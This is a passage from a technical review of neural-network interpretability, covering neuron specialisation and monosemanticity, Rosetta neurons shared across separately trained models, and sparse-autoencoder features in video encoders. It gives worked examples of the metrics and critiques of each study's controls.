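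The theorem also doesn't account for monosemanticity, as Abedsoltan and colleagues acknowledge. The neurons in the proof approach a weight of 0.89 on the predictive direction and either 0.46 or −0.46 on the cluster mean. With 25 clusters, the formula for M gives about 0.08 for neurons with the positive cluster-mean weight and 0.02 for those with the negative one. These neurons are almost perfectly specialised, but some of them respond less to their own cluster than to any other. If later training makes them exclusive to their own cluster, the theorem doesn't cover how.

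### Does specialisation save data?

A second theorem compares how many training examples a network needs with how many the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) needs. RFM learns which input directions matter on average, applies the same rescaling to every input based on this, and then predicts y from similar training examples. In this task, each predictive coordinate matters in one cluster out of 25, so on average they all matter equally. RFM therefore rescales them all equally, which doesn't help it choose the right one for a particular input.

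The theorem assumes that the cluster coordinates have no noise, and that all clusters share one function g that is bounded, not constant and limited in slope. As the number of clusters K grows, the error of an MLP trained on about K⁷ examples shrinks to zero. RFM's error doesn't shrink to zero if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of K, even if RFM receives the true average importance of every direction. The MLP in the theorem is the best fit among all networks whose weights stay below a certain total size, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. The theorem also requires far more examples than the experiments used. For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about 6 billion, while the networks in the experiments were trained on 500,000 examples.

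The experiments agree with the direction of the theorem. With one or two clusters, RFM did about as well as the MLPs. With more clusters, RFM lost much of its advantage over a method that learns no features, and the MLPs did better than both.

However, the proof doesn't need monosemantic neurons. It builds a suitable network from pairs such as

ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − r)

where p is a cluster's predictive coordinate and r is its cluster coordinate. In the neuron's own cluster, r is 1, and the difference is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as p does and then stays flat. Sums of such ramps can approximate g. In every other cluster, r is 0 and the two terms cancel exactly. Both neurons have an S of 1. With 25 clusters, the first has an M of 0.04 and the second an M of 0.006, far below chance. Removing either of them would change the network's predictions in all 25 clusters. The theorem is therefore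 an argument for why training might produce specialised neurons, but it gives no reason to expect monosemantic ones.

Another experiment supports the idea that the neurons in a layer can identify clusters collectively, whether or not any single neuron does. Abedsoltan and colleagues recorded how much each neuron of a trained ReLU network contributed to the prediction for each input, then grouped inputs with similar patterns. Separate RFMs fitted to these groups did much better than a single RFM, and almost as well as RFMs fitted to the true clusters.

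### From clusters to video

Hugging Face's implementations of V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues) and VideoMAE (Tong and colleagues) both use GELU without a gate by default. In their first experiment, Abedsoltan and colleagues found the largest gap between specialisation and monosemanticity in networks with this activation function. If the same pattern held in video encoders, many of their neurons would have weights aligned with one kind of scene but would also respond to other kinds.

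This is only weak evidence about video encoders. The synthetic networks have a single layer, and their training directly rewards using the chosen features. They also have 4,096 neurons for only 50 relevant directions in the first task and 100 in the second. An MLP layer in V-JEPA 2 Large has the same number of neurons but probably has to represent far more features, so superposition could make its neurons less pure than those in the small networks.

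M also can't be applied directly to a quantity such as direction of motion, because a continuous quantity has no clusters. We could divide the circle into equal steps and treat each direction as a cluster, but then M would depend on the number of steps. Take a neuron with activation 1 + cos θ, which prefers rightward motion:

| Directions tested | M for rightward motion | Equal response to all |
|---|---|---|
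| 4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.0625 |

The neuron is the same in every row, but it passes the threshold of one half with four directions and fails with eight. If the directions were divided finely enough, any smoothly tuned neuron would fail, however narrow its tuning. For a continuous quantity, the natural replacement for M is the share of the neuron's variance that the quantity explains.

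M would still be useful for the kinds of object or scene in which a neuron responds to motion. The rolling-ball clips of Joseph and colleagues can't be used for this because they contain only one kind of object, and with a single cluster M is 1 for every neuron by definition. Clips of balls, cars and hands, all moving in the same directions and at the same speeds, would show whether a neuron that prefers rightward motion does so for every object or only for balls.

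We could also compute a rough version of S. For each kind of object, we could estimate the average token vector and the two axes along which the vectors change with direction, then measure how much of a neuron's incoming weight vector lies in the space these three span. In V-JEPA 2 Large, whose tokens have 1,024 dimensions, a random weight vector would score about 0.05. A low score would be hard to interpret, though, because the rest of the neuron's weight might lie along directions in which the tokens hardly vary, and so have little effect on its activation.

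The small networks also suggest that separate groups of neurons may handle the motion of different kinds of object, a more specific possibility than the distributed code that Joseph and colleagues favour.

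## Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Unlike the synthetic clusters, large networks don't come with a list of their true features. One substitute is to compare two separately trained networks. If both have a neuron that is active on the same inputs, the feature it responds to is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta neurons and counted them in language and image models of increasing size, but not in video encoders.

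The name comes from an earlier paper by Dravid, Gandelsman, Efros and Shocher, *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They matched units across eight image models, three of which generate images, and typically found about 50 shared concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red. They then searched for new images in which a chosen matched unit was less active, and in one case this removed the beer from a glass. But matched units can share a mistake. In a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, matched units in two models were both active where the tongue would usually be. Both units had apparently learned the surroundings of a tongue, so comparing the two models could not have revealed the mistake.

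### How the matching works

Dravid and colleagues ran two models on the same inputs and recorded every MLP neuron after the nonlinearity. For language models, the inputs were about 10 million tokens of text. For image models, they paired a generator with an encoder, which processed 50,000 images that the generator produced.

Activations from two models must be aligned before they can be compared. Two language models may split the same text into different tokens, so Dravid and colleagues kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activations within the resulting spans. Image models may use different patch grids, so the researchers enlarged the coarser activation map to match the finer one.

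They then computed the Pearson correlation for every pair of neurons, one from each model:

sim(u, v) = average over tokens of [(u − μ_u)/σ_u] × [(v − μ_v)/σ_v]

Here u and v are the two neurons' activations at a token, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The correlation does not depend on scale or offset, so a neuron with activations 0, 1 and 4 correlates perfectly with one whose activations are 10, 12 and 18.

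A pair counts as a match only if each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning its most correlated partner in the other model. Suppose two tiny models have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| u₂ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| u₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The rule matches u₁ with v₁ and u₃ with v₃. Neuron u₂ has no match, despite its correlation of 0.80 with v₁, because v₁ correlates more strongly with u₁. A neuron without a match may therefore still have a close counterpart. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so u₃ and v₃ match at only 0.25, which shows that a Rosetta neuron is not always a close copy of its partner.

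### Controls, and the one that is missing

The matching procedure could produce pairs even if the models had nothing in common. To check, Dravid and colleagues applied it to untrained networks and found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. They also shuffled the token positions of one trained model, so that each correlation compared activations on different inputs. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, with no clear trend. The matches in trained models therefore depend on the models responding similarly to the same inputs.

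Neither control tests whether neurons are special compared with other directions in the same layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) included a random-rotation control in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with any randomly rotated axis. They averaged this difference over the other four models and called the neuron universal if the average was above 0.5.

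In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed. So only a few neurons recur far more closely than random mixtures, even between models with the same design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

### More shared neurons, but a smaller share

Dravid and colleagues found that the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power of the number of neurons N:

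number of Rosetta neurons = c × N^α

The constant c depends on which models are being compared. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, in language models with 40,000 to 2 million neurons and in image models with 40,000 to 600,000. An exponent below 1 means that the shared neurons become more numerous but make up a smaller part of the network. If the neuron count grows tenfold:

| Exponent | Rosetta neurons | Their share of all neurons |
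|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 0.6 | × 4.0 | × 0.40 |
| 0.7 | × 5.0 | × 0.50 |

For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 neurons recur, an exponent of 0.6 predicts that about 20,000 of 1 million will recur. The share that recurs falls from 5 percent to about 2 percent, and the number of neurons without a match rises from 95,000 to about 980,000.

The fits have an R² of about 0.99, but some of the curves have only three points, which makes a high R² easier to get. DINOv3, an image encoder, showed no steady growth, although its predecessor DINOv2 did. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra training constraint that keeps DINOv3's intermediate layers similar to their state earlier in training. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE have their own training objectives, so the trend may not hold for them either.

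The growth may also depend on the definition. By the stricter measure of Gurnee and colleagues, 4.16 percent of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small are universal. That is about 1,530 neurons, more than in GPT-2 medium. However, a Pythia model of about the same size as GPT-2 small had only 1.26 percent, so GPT-2 small may be an outlier.

### The capacity model

To explain the trend, Dravid and colleagues propose that features compete for a limited number of clean neurons. In their model, a network has N neurons and more than N features. The importance of feature r, w_r, is how much the feature helps to reduce the loss. Its isolation, s_r, is the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else, measured in the neuron where the feature is clearest. At s_r = 4, the feature accounts for four fifths of that neuron's variance.

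The network then chooses the isolation scores that maximise

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since raising s_r from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The limit reflects the fact that N neurons have only so much total variance to divide among the features.

The main assumption is that importance falls off as a power of rank, w_r ∝ r^(−β), with β above 1. The best allocation is then

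s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β). If a feature produces a match whenever its isolation exceeds a fixed threshold, the number of matches grows at the same rate, which is slower than N because β is above 1.

If we treat rank as continuous, the cutoff is 1 + √N for β = 2 and κ = 1. The table uses a threshold of 3.

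| | 100 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features above the threshold | 5 | 50 |
| Isolation of the 5th feature | 3.8 | 407 |
| Its share of variance in its clearest neuron | 79% | 99.8% |
| Isolation of the 200th feature | 0 | 0 |

A model with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many matches across separately trained models. Features that already had neurons responding mainly to them get much more selective neurons, while the 200th feature is still mixed with others. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

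The measured exponents don't test the model very strictly. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.7, but Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β independently, and some value of β would fit any exponent between 0 and 1. They also simulated pairs of networks and recovered the predicted exponents. But they gave the simulated neurons the isolation scores from the formula, so the simulation supports the matching procedure, not the claim that training allocates capacity this way.

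The prediction about cleanliness is a better test. Rosetta neurons seem cleaner in larger models, and Dravid and colleagues report that the unmatched neurons became less selective. The matched group is also a smaller share of the network in larger models, but that alone wouldn't explain the unmatched neurons' loss of selectivity. If the neurons themselves hadn't changed, narrowing the matched group would move some fairly clean neurons into the unmatched group and make that group look cleaner too. The strength of this evidence depends on how they measured selectivity.

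### A multimodal model as judge

For image models, Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron was monosemantic. They gave it the 20 images with the highest average activation for that neuron, along with maps of where the neuron was active in each image, and asked whether one visual feature explained all of them. They tested five separate sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the generators, the share judged monosemantic rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

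An appendix reports a reliability study on randomly chosen OpenCLIP neurons. After seeing the 20 images that most activate a neuron, GPT-5.4 tried to pick out the images that activate the same neuron from a set of ten new ones. Five of the ten ranked just below the top 20, and the other five came from the bottom half of the ranking. GPT-5.4 classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It found 70 percent of the activating images and wrongly chose about 11 percent of the others.

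This shows that the judge can often work out what a neuron's strongest responses have in common, but not that its verdicts on monosemanticity are right. The activating test images are ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000, so they come from the same extreme as the first 20. Top examples had already misled researchers about units in image networks and BERT. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to clocks and half as strongly to dogs. If the collection has at least 25 good pictures of clocks, no dog will appear among the activating images in either stage. The judge will conclude that the neuron detects only clocks and will still do well on the reliability test.

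Showing the judge more images, up to 50, lowered the share of neurons it called monosemantic but left the gap between the two groups about the same. The gap is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. It could still partly reflect which layers the neurons are in, because the appendix describes the comparison neurons as a random sample and doesn't mention matching them by layer. If Rosetta neurons are more common in early layers, where features are simple, such as edges and textures, they could appear more monosemantic for that reason.

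For language models, Dravid and colleagues instead measured whether a neuron's output weights favour a small set of words. They found the same pattern, but this measure reflects which words a neuron promotes in the output, not what activates it.

### Testing one neuron against known labels

One experiment avoids the problem of top examples by ranking a whole dataset. Dravid and colleagues chose a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose top examples in a general text collection were JavaScript code. They then used it to search a different collection, which contains functions in six programming languages and is about 6 percent JavaScript. They ranked every function by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection.

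The score is F1, which combines the share of selected text that is JavaScript with the share of all JavaScript that was selected. As a practical test, the researchers also trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript.

| Selection | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
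| True JavaScript labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

An F1 of 0.98 means that only about 2 percent of the code the neuron selected was in another language. Because JavaScript is rare in the collection, the neuron wrongly selected little more than 0.1 percent of all the other code. This false-alarm rate is far lower than any reported for object detectors in image networks. The neuron was also chosen before anyone looked at this dataset.

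The result still doesn't show that the neuron is monosemantic. The functions are about 276 tokens long on average, and averaging activations over that many tokens can turn a weak tendency into a near-perfect classifier. Suppose a neuron's activation is only 0.3 standard deviations higher on JavaScript tokens than on other code. If the tokens varied independently, averaging would shrink the noise by a factor of √276, or about 17, and the gap between functions would be 5 standard deviations. That is enough for an F1 of about 0.98, even though the language would explain less than 1 percent of the neuron's variance from token to token. Real tokens in the same function tend to resemble each other, so the actual neuron is probably much more selective than this, but the published score isn't enough to determine how much more. The test also covers only six languages and compares just one neuron of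 each kind.

### What recurrence says about meaning

In the capacity model, recurrence directly indicates purity. If two matched neurons both have isolation s, their correlation is s/(1 + s), which is also the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the shared feature. A correlation of 0.8 would then mean that the shared feature explains 80 percent of each neuron's variance.

This relies on the two neurons' other responses being unrelated. If both neurons respond to rightward motion and to a position right of centre in the same proportions, their correlation is 1 although neither is monosemantic. Separately trained networks could easily share such a mixture, since they learn from similar data in which the same things tend to occur together. The missing tongue is an example of this.

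A neuron that recurs across models can also have a single meaning that isn't very interesting. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons whose activation depends only on a token's position in the text.

Two neurons can also correlate strongly while responding to different rare features. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons within the same model, and suggest that some of them may respond to the same common features but different rare ones. Suppose two neurons respond equally to something present in 10 percent of inputs, and each responds just as strongly to a different thing present in 0.1 percent. Their correlation is still about 0.99. On a dataset where the rare things are common, the two neurons would no longer match, and neither would appear to respond to a single feature.

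Recurring neurons seem to contribute to a network's performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that ablating them significantly raises a model's loss, and that over 80 percent of them remain universal at later stages of training. Recurrence is therefore a good way to choose which neurons to study first, but claims about what each one represents need separate evidence.

Two networks may represent the same things even if their neurons don't match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared video models, including VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 Large, by tracing each action in a classifier's output back to a vector inside the encoder. The arrangement of these vectors was similar across models, but only up to a rotation. Since a rotation mixes the coordinates, two encoders can have similar arrangements without any matching neurons.

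### Matching V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE

No published study appears to have matched individual neurons between V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Musa et al. and Kim et al. ran both encoder families on the same clips, but they compared probe scores and whole token vectors.

The nearest precedent is *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, by Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024). They grouped similar activations in the attention layers of four video models, two of them versions of VideoMAE, and looked for groups that cover the same regions of the same videos. They found 40 matching sets, each containing one group from each model. The average overlap was 17.1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible sets, partly because they kept only sets with an overlap above 15 percent. The shared groups in early layers mostly encoded position, and those in middle layers tracked objects.

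Matching neurons would be fairly easy. The Large versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE have the same number of layers and MLP neurons. Both also cut a clip into the same blocks, so their tokens line up without resizing, as long as no part of the clip is hidden from VideoMAE. Direction, speed, position, object and background should vary independently across the clips. Researchers could use half of the clips to find the matches and the other half to measure what the matched neurons respond to.

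Subtracting each neuron's average activation at each token position before computing correlations would help. Otherwise, two neurons that are always active along the top edge of the frame would match each other regardless of what the clip shows. Separately scoring the tokens that the object passes over would also help, because a small ball covers only a few of a clip's tokens and the background would otherwise dominate the correlation.

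The random-rotation control would be essential here. Suppose each encoder has a layer of 4,096 broadly tuned neurons with random preferred directions, and the clips differ only in direction. The correlation between two neurons is then the cosine of the angle between their preferred directions. Most neurons would have a counterpart in the other encoder whose preferred direction is within a tenth of a degree of their own, and about half would have a mutual match with a correlation of almost exactly 1. Randomly rotated axes would match just as well, so these matches would not be evidence about single neurons. Varying the clips' other properties weakens such matches but doesn't remove them.

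The test should therefore compare correlations for real neurons with those for rotated axes from the same layers. If the real neurons had clearly higher correlations, some of the same features would lie on single neurons in both encoders, despite their different training tasks. The held-out clips could then show whether direction explains more variance in matched neurons than in unmatched ones, and whether any matched neurons merely track position.

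## Sparse autoencoder features as an alternative to neurons in video

If an encoder spreads a feature over many neurons, researchers who examine neurons one at a time will miss it. They can look for such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns its own directions in a layer's activation space. They can then test each direction as they would a neuron, by checking what activates it and what changes when they remove it.

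### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the Base version of VideoMAE and on DINOv2, an image encoder that processes each frame separately. The SAE takes one token's vector x, which has 768 numbers, and computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e))

x̂ = W_d z + b_pre

W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, and b_pre and b_e are learned offsets. The first line gives each of 6,144 features an activation, then keeps the 64 highest and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the token from those 64. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating.

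The dictionary has eight times as many features as the token has coordinates, which leaves room for features in superposition. In the earlier example of three features stored in two neurons, an SAE that had learned the three directions would activate only its unit for stripes on a clip with stripes alone.

The standard SAE on DINOv2 had an R² of 0.454, so its reconstruction missed more than half of the variance in the tokens. A motion signal can account for much less variance than that. Kim and colleagues found that in V-JEPA 2.1 Large, the part of the token vectors that changes when a clip runs backwards made up about 6 percent of the variance. An SAE could leave out a signal of this size entirely and still have a high R².

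### Scoring a feature by what activates it

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a MonoSemanticity score (MS). Unlike the score for neurons in small networks with known clusters, it needs no list of true features, but it does need a measure of similarity between inputs. The activations of each unit are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a_n is the rescaled activation on image n, and s_nm is the cosine similarity that a separate encoder gives to images n and m, then

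MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on two pictures of parrots and 0.5 on a picture of a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the ruler. The pairs have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so MS is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.5. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but its reported scores only fit the version above.)

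To check MS against human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched MS on 79 percent of 1,000 questions, and on 93.5 percent of those where the two scores differed by more than 0.8. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated a unit, so the study did not test weaker responses.

They then compared SAE features with neurons in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream or of the final projection, not MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to be clean. With similarities computed using DINOv2, the best neuron in every layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The averages were much closer, at 0.0135 for neurons and 0.03 to 0.23 for SAE features.

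Much of this gap may reflect how rarely SAE features are active rather than how clean they are. A residual-stream coordinate takes some value on every image, and after rescaling, most images probably fall near the middle of its range. MS then weights all pairs similarly, so it is close to the average similarity between images, whatever the coordinate responds to. The worst neuron in each layer also scored 0.01, which fits this explanation.

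In a made-up example, 1 percent of images show parrots. Any two parrot images have a similarity of 1, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. A unit has activation 1 on the parrot images, 0 on a handful of others and 0.5 on the rest. Its MS is only 0.0004. Subtracting 0.5 and applying ReLU would raise the score to 1, even though the parrot images already had the highest activations. A fairer comparison would threshold the raw coordinates, and randomly rotated ones, so that they were active as rarely as the SAE features.

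The top scores of the widest SAEs are also somewhat suspect. The lowest scores in those SAEs are about −0.1, which is possible only if about ten images account for most of a feature's activation. A feature that depends on so few images could score 1.00 because of a few near-duplicate photographs.

### When all clips look alike

Dokme and Vishwanath applied MS to the clips that activate each feature most. VideoMAE's SAE features looked far cleaner than DINOv2's only when similarity was measured in each encoder's own feature space, where VideoMAE's scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When CLIP supplied the similarities for both, every average was about 0.68.

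A similarity space can inflate the score. Suppose every clip's vector has length 1, and two clips have a similarity of 0.9 if they are of the same kind and 0.1 if they are of different kinds. If we add a coordinate with the value 5 to every vector, a similarity of s becomes (s + 25)/26.

| Clips that activate the feature equally | MS in the first space | MS with the extra coordinate |
|---|---|---|
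| Four of one kind | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| Two each of two kinds | 0.37 | 0.976 |
| All clips, of very many kinds | 0.10 | 0.965 |

The extra coordinate carries no information, yet a feature that doesn't distinguish between clips now scores 0.97. VideoMAE's vectors may also share a large common component. If we know b, the average similarity of any two clips, we can correct for this by using (MS − b)/(1 − b). The corrected scores for the three features are 0.89, 0.30 and 0 in both spaces.

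Dokme and Vishwanath conclude from the CLIP scores that the two encoders produce equally monosemantic features. The scores don't establish this without a baseline, the average similarity of two random clips. The averages for two encoders and six kinds of SAE all lie between 0.668 and 0.683, as we would expect if the score mostly reflected how similar any two clips are. Judging by the scores Pach and colleagues report for raw neurons, CLIP gives two random ImageNet photographs a similarity of about 0.48. The clips here come from Something-Something-v2 and nearly all show hands and objects, so their average similarity is probably higher.

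CLIP also compares motion poorly, because it processes one frame at a time. If a video's vector is the average of its frames' vectors, a video and its reversed copy have a similarity of 1. A feature active only for left-to-right pushes would then score no higher than one also active for the same videos in reverse.

SigLIP, a model of the same type, carries enough information about position for a linear probe to read motion direction in natural clips. Cosine similarity may still reflect little of that information, because it depends on the whole vector, where objects and background may count for much more, while a probe can pick out one useful axis. Kim and colleagues also measured how consistently a change in playback speed shifts an encoder's vectors across different videos, and found 0.080 for V-JEPA and 0.0016 for SigLIP on their scale.

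### Features that flicker

In video, TopK can switch features on or off between frames even when the token barely changes. Suppose it keeps the two largest of three features, whose values are 5, 3.1 and 3.0 in one frame and 5, 3.0 and 3.1 in the next. The second feature drops from 3.1 to 0, and the third jumps from 0 to 3.1.

Dokme and Vishwanath measured this flicker with lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and its activation at the same place in the next. It averaged 0.435 for the raw coordinates of DINOv2 and 0.277 for the SAE features. Smoothing the SAE features afterwards raised it to 0.280 at best and made a linear probe much worse at identifying the action in a clip.

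Their remedy was a contrastive loss. For the features z at place p in frame t, it is

−log [ exp(sim(z_t,p , z_t+1,p)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_t,p , z_t+1,j)/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar tokens, and j runs over the tokens in the comparison, including the one at p. The loss is small when a token's features resemble those at the same place in the next frame more than those elsewhere. In one version, labeled "nested dictionary" in the table, the autoencoder also had to reconstruct each token using only a fifth of the dictionary.

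| DINOv2 representation | R² | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive SAE, nested dictionary | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The basic contrastive SAE recovers only a small part of the lost continuity, and its R² falls by 0.134. The nested version restores continuity completely but explains only 28 percent of the variance.

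Continuity at a fixed place is a questionable goal for studying motion. If a ball covers a token's square in just one of 16 frames, a perfect detector of moving balls is active there in only that frame, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.07. The contrastive loss would discourage the SAE from learning such a feature. A feature for the table under the ball would score much better.

### Removing ten features

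Dokme and Vishwanath tested which SAE features of DINOv2 matter for recognising actions. They trained a linear probe on the features, set those with the largest probe weights to zero, and tested the same probe again. They followed the approach of *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which treats SAE features as hypotheses to test by intervention.

| Features removed | Standard SAE, largest weights | Contrastive SAE, largest weights | Contrastive SAE, random |
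|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing ten features from the contrastive SAE lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, while removing ten random ones did not lower it. Dokme and Vishwanath take this to show that the contrastive loss concentrates the probe's signal in a few features. But removing 100 features lowered accuracy less than removing ten, so the ten can't simply contain information that the others lack. The probe may rely on large positive and negative weights that normally cancel, in which case removing a few features upsets the balance and removing more partly restores it. Retraining the probe after each removal would show how much information was lost.

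The random control is also easy to beat, because most of the 6,144 features probably have small weights. Action accuracy doesn't show that the learned directions mean anything. When Dokme and Vishwanath fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained only the encoder, accuracy was 19.6 percent, versus 19.7 percent with a learned decoder.

They didn't tie any of these features to a measured physical quantity. Some of the action labels describe motion, such as pushing something from left to right, but a feature that helps predict such a label might respond to the hand's position rather than to motion.

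### Testing SAE features against known motion

Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, compared SAE features with known quantities. They rendered 3,000 clips of a white ball whose velocity changes. For each clip, they recorded a feature's activation at the token containing the ball and computed its covariance over time with the ball's speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, acceleration or direction.

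The choice of starting points in the rolling-ball clips deals with the position problem. The ball starts anywhere in an area much larger than the frame, often out of view, so at every time step it is equally likely to be at any point in the frame. A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same expected activation at every step, and its average covariance with any motion quantity is zero.

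In a one-dimensional example from the paper's appendix, a ball has velocity 0 at the first step and 2 at the second. A position feature has activation 2 when the ball is between 0 and 1, 1 when it is between 2 and 3, and 0 elsewhere.

| Start | Activations | Covariance with velocity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −2 and −1 | 0, then 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 2, then 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
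| Between 2 and 3 | 1, then 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The three starting ranges are equally likely. The covariances cancel but the correlations don't, so a test based on average correlation would wrongly identify a motion feature.

Li and colleagues trained an SAE on the final layer of each encoder. They penalized the total activation instead of fixing the number of active features, as TopK does, because TopK features flicker. TimeSformer and one of the two VideoMAE encoders had further training on the action labels of Something-Something-v2. In the table, "active" means that a feature responded enough to the ball clips to be tested.

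| Encoder | Raw axes that passed | SAE features active | SAE features that passed | Passed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 70.3% | 571 of 6,144 | 172 | 170 |
| VideoMAE, trained on actions | 92.1% | 637 of 6,144 | 109 | 19 |
| V-JEPA 2 Large | 28.7% | 2,783 of 8,192 | 62 | 57 |
| TimeSformer | 55.5% | 93 of 6,144 | 13 | 13 |
| DINOv2 | 0% | 597 of 6,144 | 0 | 0 |

These results are good evidence that some SAE features depend on more than the ball's current position, but they don't show that those features are monosemantic. Li and colleagues also ran the test on an artificial 768-dimensional representation that stored five motion quantities along perpendicular axes. The test detected directions with only 0.004 percent of their squared length in the space spanned by those axes. A random direction would have about 0.65 percent there, so a unit can pass the test even when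 motion contributes very little to it.

Li and colleagues don't know why acceleration dominates. It may be because some features track time within the clip. Their definition counts such features as non-static, and if average acceleration differs between time steps, these features would covary with it. DINOv2 couldn't reveal this problem, because it receives no information about a frame's position in the clip.

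The low counts for direction are easier to explain, because Li and colleagues express direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. A perfect "moving right" feature, with activation cos θ, responds equally to θ and −θ, so its covariance with the angle is zero when upward and downward paths are equally common. It would fail the test for direction, though it could pass the test for horizontal velocity.

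The final layer of V-JEPA 2 was also an unpromising choice, because only 2 of its 1,024 raw axes passed for horizontal velocity, compared with 277 at layer 11. An SAE trained near layer 8, where Joseph and colleagues found that direction becomes readable, would be a better test.

### Can an SAE feature stand for one quantity?

A feature can pass the test for speed without being a speed feature. In a second set of clips, Li and colleagues made speed and acceleration rise and fall together. With the same SAE, the number of V-JEPA 2 features that passed the speed test increased from 4 to 64.

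They go further and argue that, within their framework, it isn't meaningful to say that a direction encodes one particular quantity. Suppose a layer stores velocity v along one axis d_v and acceleration a along another, d_a. The same activations can be written as

v d_v + a d_a = v (d_v + d_a) + (a − v) d_a

On the right, velocity has a different axis, and the second quantity is acceleration minus velocity. The activations alone can't determine which description is correct. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of clips can separate velocity from every other quantity that could in principle vary independently of it.

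This is a serious objection to claims about the "true" speed direction, but less so to a claim about a unit's activation that names the alternatives in advance. We can still measure how much of the activation is explained by speed, and how much more by acceleration, using clips where the two vary independently.

In the artificial representation, eight of 6,144 SAE features passed the test, but none closely matched a single motion quantity either. The closest match had a cosine of 0.76 with vertical velocity, but also 0.29 with horizontal velocity and 0.20 with acceleration. This SAE was trained on only 19,200 vectors, so more data might have helped.

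Removing features from real encoders gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues erased the directions of the 62 motion features from V-JEPA 2, accuracy on 174 actions fell from 68.1 to 57.8 percent. Erasing 62 control features with little relation to motion instead lowered it more, to 54.0 percent. In the VideoMAE trained on actions, erasing the motion features lowered accuracy from 62.9 to 57.2 percent, while erasing the control features lowered it only to 60.2 percent.

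They also changed single features, which steering with probe directions doesn't do. One feature in that VideoMAE had passed the test for horizontal velocity. Setting it to a large constant switched the label between turning the camera left and turning it right on 62 percent of clips. In V-JEPA 2, though, features with little relation to motion switched labels about as often as motion features did.

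### A dictionary can create direction detectors

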